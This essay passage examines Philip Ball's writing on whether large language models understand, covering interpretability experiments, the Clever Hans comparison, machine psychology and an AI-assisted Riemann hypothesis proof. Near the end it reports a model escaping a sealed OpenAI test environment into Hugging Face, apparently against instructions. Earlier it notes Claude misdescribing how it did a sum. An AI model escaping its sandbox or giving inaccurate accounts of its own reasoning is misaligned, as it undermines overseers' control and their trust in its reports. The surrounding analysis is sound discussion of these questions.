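| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number wrong |
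|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Between the third row and the last, accuracy per token rises modestly, from 0.80 to 0.95, while the all-or-nothing score goes from 0.11 to 0.60. The improvement looks sudden in the middle column alone but steady if you count wrong tokens.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that small models were already giving higher probabilities to the right answers while their test scores were still near chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because they also appear on tasks where the model only has to choose a category. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smoother measures remove some jumps and leave others. In some cases, training the same model from different random starting points produces two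 distinct groups of models, one with the ability and one without.

Whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually doesn't tell us whether it amounts to understanding. A pupil who gets slightly better at long multiplication every week may well understand it, and one who suddenly gets everything right may be copying from an answer key. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't count against Ball's kind of emergence, since knowledge could arise gradually from scale.

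### Looking inside the models

Ball observes that you could program a new Apple laptop to behave exactly like a 1980s Atari, although the two machines use completely different software. He intends this to show that matching behaviour doesn't prove matching processes. But an emulator works by keeping a copy of the state of the Atari's memory and processor, and updating it as the Atari would. An engineer who examined the laptop would find that state. So one system can imitate another by modelling it, and we can check whether it does by examining the system.

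In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move in the board game Othello from lists of moves. The lists contained only the names of squares, with no rules or description of the board. The network learned to make legal moves almost every time. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe of a network with random weights.

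A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's internal activity to make the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which the network could not have memorised.

Ball quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote that GPT-4 "has no model of the world" and only looks at correlations between words. But Othello-GPT shows that a system can acquire a model by learning correlations. It was trained only to find correlations between moves, and that training produced a model of the board. Othello is a tiny world, though, and a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas English sentences give far less information about the situations they describe.

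Similar evidence comes from stories about belief. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces how a Llama model with 70 billion parameters handles stories in which two characters each change something, sometimes without the other seeing. The model tags each character, object and state with markers for their order in the story, then uses the tags to look up the state that goes with a given character. If the text says that one character can see the other, the model also brings in what the first one saw. People probably don't do it this way, but the method does keep track of who knows what.

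Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a simplified stand-in for the network with more interpretable parts, traced which parts contributed to an answer, and tested the result by changing activity in the real model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, it produced "Sacramento". So the model had combined two facts rather than simply memorising the answer.

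Claude's way of doing arithmetic is stranger. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the total while another works out that the last digit must be 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, Claude described the method children learn at school, in which you carry the one. This supports Ball, because the method isn't the human one and a follow-up question wouldn't have revealed it. But it is a method for adding, and it works on far more than a few memorised sums.

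The best support for Ball's view comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues. They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits very accurately. Newton explained such orbits with a single law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had found that law, it should have been easy to adapt to predicting forces. But it predicted them badly, and the formulas that best described its predictions were nonsense that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

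The difference from Othello-GPT makes sense, because working out the legal moves in Othello requires something like a representation of the board, while continuing an ellipse doesn't require knowing why planets follow it. Learning to predict seems to produce as much of a world model as the predictions require, which is sometimes much less than we would call understanding.

### What would count against the shortcut argument?

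Ball says that LLMs are "too complex to decipher". If he were right, we could never find out whether a model had used a shortcut, and no one could ever refute his argument. The experiments above show that he overstated the difficulty. He is closer to the truth about complete explanations. The Anthropic researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though a partial explanation can still be enough to detect a particular shortcut. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team was shifting its focus to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Lindsey reports more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though the team doesn't yet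 consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Ullman thinks good behaviour alone could not refute Ball. He wrote in 2023 that later models might pass every variation of his stories and that one could still deny them a theory of mind, because we judge people partly by the processes we assume produce their behaviour. A recorded "have a nice day", for example, isn't friendly. Agüera y Arcas, who equates understanding with passing every possible test, would have to disagree.

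Ullman is right as a matter of logic, but no result can count against the general version of the argument, which is that there is some unspecified shortcut. A specific shortcut can be tested, as it was with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Melanie Mitchell discusses the case in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans was watching the questioner for small movements that told him when to stop tapping his hoof. If so, Hans would fail when the questioner didn't know the answer, and he did. Ullman's own experiments and those of You and colleagues also tested specific shortcuts. When a model passes after researchers have blocked a particular shortcut, that shortcut, at least, can't explain the result.

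Evidence from inside the model could go further. For Alice's sentence, researchers would look for the activity that represents who is ill, switch it from the mother to Alice, and then ask the model who should stay in bed, who might be infectious and who would like some soup. If the answers all changed together, it would be hard to keep calling the model's method a shortcut. Ball could still object that the model has never been ill, but that is his argument from experience, which would have to succeed without the argument about shortcuts.

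## Where does Ball stand between the sceptics and those who say models understand?

In Prospect, Ball describes a debate between people who think an LLM only matches patterns and people who think it grasps the concepts behind its words. He joins neither side. Most of his arguments are ones that sceptics also make, but he ends by suggesting that we may have built a new kind of mind, which few sceptics would accept.

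### The two camps

The main sceptics Ball quotes are Rodney Brooks and Gary Marcus. Brooks wrote that GPT-4 "cannot reason", has no model of the world and "doesn't even know there is a world". Marcus thinks that LLMs aren't remotely intelligent and that "literally everything that the system says is bullshit". Ball also quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who said that LLMs "can neither plan nor reason".

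Some of these complaints have held up better than others. A system that produces long, valid proofs of theorems nobody had proved before can reason, in any ordinary sense of the word, so the sceptics are now wrong on that point. The charge of "bullshit" is harder to judge. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for talk produced without any concern for whether it is true. If Marcus means something similar, the charge was fair against a model trained only to continue text from the internet, but it is much less fair against one trained on whether a proof checker accepts its work. It still has some force when a model is trained on the judgments of people who can be charmed. Brooks's remark about not knowing there is a world concerns grounding, which proving theorems cannot settle.

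Blaise Agüera y Arcas is on the other side. Ball reports that he believes LLMs "truly understand" the concepts underlying their words. Agüera y Arcas's own claim is narrower. He says that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". He doesn't claim that the models have an understanding no test could detect, so his position is harder to refute than Ball's paraphrase of it.

Language researchers were almost evenly split in a 2022 survey cited by Mitchell and Krakauer. The survey asked whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

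### A nonhuman form of understanding

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggest a third possibility, which Ball takes up. An LLM's behaviour may be "a new, nonhuman form of understanding" rather than "competence without comprehension", Daniel Dennett's phrase for doing something well without knowing what one is doing.

Mitchell and Krakauer argue that people understand through concepts, which are compact mental models of how things work. A child who knows why a cup holds water can predict what will happen with a bucket, a hat or a cup with a hole in it. An LLM relies instead on an enormous number of statistical relations. Mitchell and Krakauer compare this with AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, since both seem to have intuitions alien to ours. They expect the two kinds of understanding to suit different problems, with statistical models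 doing best where there is a vast amount of recorded knowledge, and people where there is little data but a strong causal mechanism to find. Ball liked this idea, presumably because he already thought of minds as adapted to niches.

By then even the people most impressed by LLMs agreed that the models weren't like us. Prospect quotes the Microsoft researchers who saw early signs of general intelligence in GPT-4 but still called its patterns of intelligence "decidedly not humanlike". Geoffrey Hinton said much the same. The camps disagree about whether something so unlike human thought should be called "understanding".

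Ball argues that we shouldn't use the human mind as the measure of understanding. On this view, sceptics can't conclude that a model doesn't understand just because it doesn't work like a brain, and enthusiasts can't conclude that it thinks as they do just because it answers as they would. Ball thinks the enthusiasts' mistake is also dangerous, because we might misuse a real intelligence if we assume it has human motives.

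"Nonhuman understanding" could apply to almost anything. If a pocket calculator doesn't have a nonhuman understanding of arithmetic, we need to know what an LLM has that the calculator lacks, and Ball doesn't tell us. A bat finds moths by listening for echoes, which no person does, but we still say it knows where a moth is because it can catch moths in woods it has never visited and adjusts when they dodge. This suggests a rough standard for machines too, that they should be able to apply an ability to unfamiliar cases and correct themselves when something changes. LLMs meet this standard better than a calculator, which can do new sums but nothing else with numbers, though they do so unevenly.

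Ball proposes investigating whether models understand through what he calls machine psychology. Researchers would use cognitive and behavioural tests on AI systems, much as they do on animals, without assuming that the systems have minds like ours. A model is in some ways a better subject than an animal, because an experimenter can make a thousand identical copies of it, change one word of the question for each, and then examine its internal workings. But an LLM, unlike an animal, has probably been trained on descriptions of every famous test in psychology, so the experimenter needs new ones.

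Mitchell still argues for this sort of care. In 2026 she used Clever Hans to argue that an impressive answer is where the investigation should start. She has also objected to the many reports that described a model as "going rogue" when it escaped from a sealed test environment at OpenAI and got into Hugging Face, a data platform. In Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, she points out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that the engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place," she concludes.

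She is surely right about the security. But an open route doesn't explain why the model took it. Coxon, a former Anthropic employee whose warnings prompted Ball's column, said the model had acted against its engineers' instructions. If so, a machine psychologist would want to know what in its training made it do that, whether it would do it again, and whether clearer instructions would have stopped it. Ball treats the episode almost entirely as a story about careless people. He could blame them and still want answers to those questions, which are the kind he asked researchers to take seriously in 2023.

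### Did Ball change his mind?

In January 2023 Ball wrote in Nautilus that ChatGPT possesses no thought. By that summer he was writing in Prospect that it might be time to consider "whether we are inventing an entirely new kind of mind". In between, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and Ball had read Mitchell and Krakauer.

The two essays could be consistent if "thought" in January meant human thought, of the kind a writer wants to share with a reader. An LLM could lack that and still have a mind of some other sort. But Ball doesn't draw this distinction in the Prospect essay, and he repeats much of his January case there. He writes that AI researchers have given up on machines that think in favour of ones that match "permutations of words" without trying to develop understanding. But a few pages later he says that we can't tell how much of an LLM's performance is mindless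 correlation, and at the end he says that "we do not know what kinds of mind these machines have".

Ball's argument supports the claim that we don't know *whether* LLMs have minds. But in the essay's last paragraph he says we don't know *what kinds* they have, which assumes, without support from his argument, that they have some. He did change his view that year, from a flat denial to an open question.

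Ball also uses the word "mind" more loosely in this essay than in his book, which made experience a condition of having one. In the essay, he wonders whether researchers have made "zombie minds" so good that the researchers have fooled themselves. A zombie mind behaves normally but has no inner life, which makes it a contradiction by the book's definition.

Ball's essay in Prospect is an exception, and loose wording explains it better than a change of definition, since the looser usage didn't continue. In December 2024 he preferred to call AI a mirror rather than any kind of mind. In the summer of 2026 he brought Sloman's "space of possible minds" into a column about whether AI is conscious. He saw no reason to suppose that LLMs have the "special sauce" that would make them conscious, but left open what might be possible if anyone found it. He had been similarly open in 2022, when he called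 the claim about LaMDA absurd but thought there was an interesting discussion to be had about whether AI could ever be sentient. His view on AI consciousness has therefore hardly changed in four years.

Ball has always held that large language models are not minds like ours, but he has gone back and forth on the stronger claim that they are not minds of any sort.

### The sceptical columns

By 2025 Ball sounded like a sceptic. In The New World's *AI is a bubble that is going to burst*, he complains that chatbots mimic conversation so well that we credit them with powers "they don't really possess", such as a true understanding of concepts. He makes this remark in passing, in a column about the stock market, and gives no new argument for it, so it should count for less than the essay in which he considered the question at length.

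The column does contain one argument. Ball mocks the tech industry for claiming that AI works in the same way as the human mind and will therefore match it as the systems grow. He is right that the claim about how AI works is naive, but the conclusion could still be true, because a machine might match human abilities by quite different means. His own best idea undermines his complaint, since he had asked in Prospect whether it was time to stop assuming that humanlike ability requires humanlike cognition.

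He also wrote that much of AI's help to science came from "old-fashioned" machine learning, which looks for patterns in specialised data. He said LLMs had "their uses" but were filling the world with mindless slop. A year later, a chatbot helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In the autumn of 2026 Ball criticised the people who build the systems. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Ball thinks both men are sincere. He reasonably asks how Hubinger got his number, but he also holds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he adds that the industry's leaders have promoted the myth of their own genius for so long that they now seem to believe it.

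Ball has a point, since an engineer can train a model without knowing much about minds, and he would rather hear from cognitive scientists. Hinton fits this criticism less well, as his first degree was in experimental psychology. But we can't judge whether a claim is true from people's motives for making it. Agüera y Arcas made the same mistake in the other direction when he attributed scepticism about LLMs to "inchoate anxiety about human uniqueness". Ball writes in Prospect that the real counter-argument to the warnings concerns their "framing" rather than the probabilities. But a badly framed warning can still be correct, and we would need the probabilities to find out.

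### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is an infinite sum over the whole numbers:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Euler had found that the same function is also a product, with one factor for each prime:

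ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

The sum and the product agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Each factor equals 1 + 1/*p*ˢ + 1/*p*²ˢ + …, and multiplying all the factors out produces each term of the sum once. A function built from all the whole numbers therefore contains information about the primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and showed that its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how the primes are distributed. He conjectured that every zero has a real part of ½, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

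This limits how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula estimates that there are 37,607,950,281 primes below a trillion, which is 38,263 more than the true number, 37,607,912,018. If the hypothesis holds, the error at that size can't be more than about 1.1 million. A similar limit, which grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number, applies to numbers far too large for any computer to count up to.

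Ball had been following AI's progress in mathematics. In October, OpenAI had posted over 700 AI-written papers, one of which proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. It shows that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edges of the region where they could lie, but not that they all lie on one line. Ball then went to a packed meeting at the Royal Society, where the number theorist James Maynard called the quasi-Riemann proof the most important result in his field for a century. Ball's column about the meeting appeared on 11 November and mentioned that the full hypothesis was still unsettled, but it was settled nine days later. Ball wrote in Marginalia that "right now in maths a month is a long time."

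He calls the proof a milestone for more than just mathematics. The summary above his column on the proof in The New World calls it very impressive but tells people to "calm down" about an "alien-like superior intelligence". This is compatible with his willingness to call LLMs alien in 2023, because calling an intelligence "superior" ranks minds on a single scale, which he has always refused to do.

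In 2023 Ball doubted that a language model could ever truly innovate. If he meant that an LLM could never produce anything important that people hadn't already produced, he was wrong. Claude can't have reshuffled somebody else's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. The method also proves the generalised hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions. Some of the credit belongs to Levent Alpöge. In "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A new result may also come from a very long combination of old techniques, without any new idea, and it is hard to say how many new ideas this proof contains until mathematicians have digested it.

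The mathematician Kit Yates is less cautious than Ball. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), he expects us to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook people at "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Others have looked for something AI still can't do. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who said AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a *question* as good as Riemann's. Häggström, who in 2025 had bet on AI to solve the problem, calls this moving the goalposts. Asking good questions is a separate skill, but almost no human mathematician has come up with a question that good either.

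### Who will explain the proof?

Ball puts more weight on explanation than on creativity. After the Royal Society meeting, he pointed out that we can be sure a proof is right without knowing why it works. He reported complaints that OpenAI's papers made no real attempt to explain their results or explore what followed from them. One speaker compared the papers to the undigested notebooks of a genius. Ball thinks mathematicians will now earn respect by making sense of proofs rather than by finding them first.

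The Riemann proof looked like a perfect example. Ball describes it as a document of 250,000 pages and 17 million lines of code that people essentially can't read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says the pages came from an attempt to produce a readable version, which Alpöge himself called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The code was for Lean, the proof checker. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks it was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written.

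The proof has since been shortened. In "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein reports checks of a version with only 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, five days before Ball's essay appeared. That is less than half a per cent of the original length. At fifty lines to a page, it would fill about 1,500 pages instead of 340,000. Short code can be harder to follow than long code, but a few determined specialists could work through it. The length of the first version evidently had more to do with how the proof was found than with what is needed to prove the theorem. In the same month, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, ran a headline with the words "a human proof emerges".

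The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than Ball. They argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it, so the AI's work doesn't count as one. But they admit that mathematicians' proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so on their definition an argument with gaps can be a proof, while one that a computer has checked at every step may not be. It seems better to say, with Ball, that the Riemann hypothesis is proved and that we would like to know why it is true. Otherwise, we would have to say that it was still unproved on 20 November and became proved later, when somebody was able to read the code.

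Marginalia's introduction to Ball's essay calls explaining "a human endeavor", with no time limit. Ball was more careful in The New World, where he wrote that exposition would be the human skill in demand "for now", and that it remained to be seen whether this would change. His caution is wise, because OpenAI's models may have been able to write good explanations for the hundreds of papers it published without them, and LLMs already explain simpler proofs to students every day.

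Ball does have an argument that could support the stronger claim, though he made it about school essays. In 2023 he said that good writing depends on taking the reader's point of view, and that an LLM has no notion of an audience. If that is still true, AI will keep finding proofs but explaining them badly. Mathematicians could test this by giving one group an AI's explanation of the Riemann proof and another group a specialist's, then seeing which group could use the method on a problem new to both.
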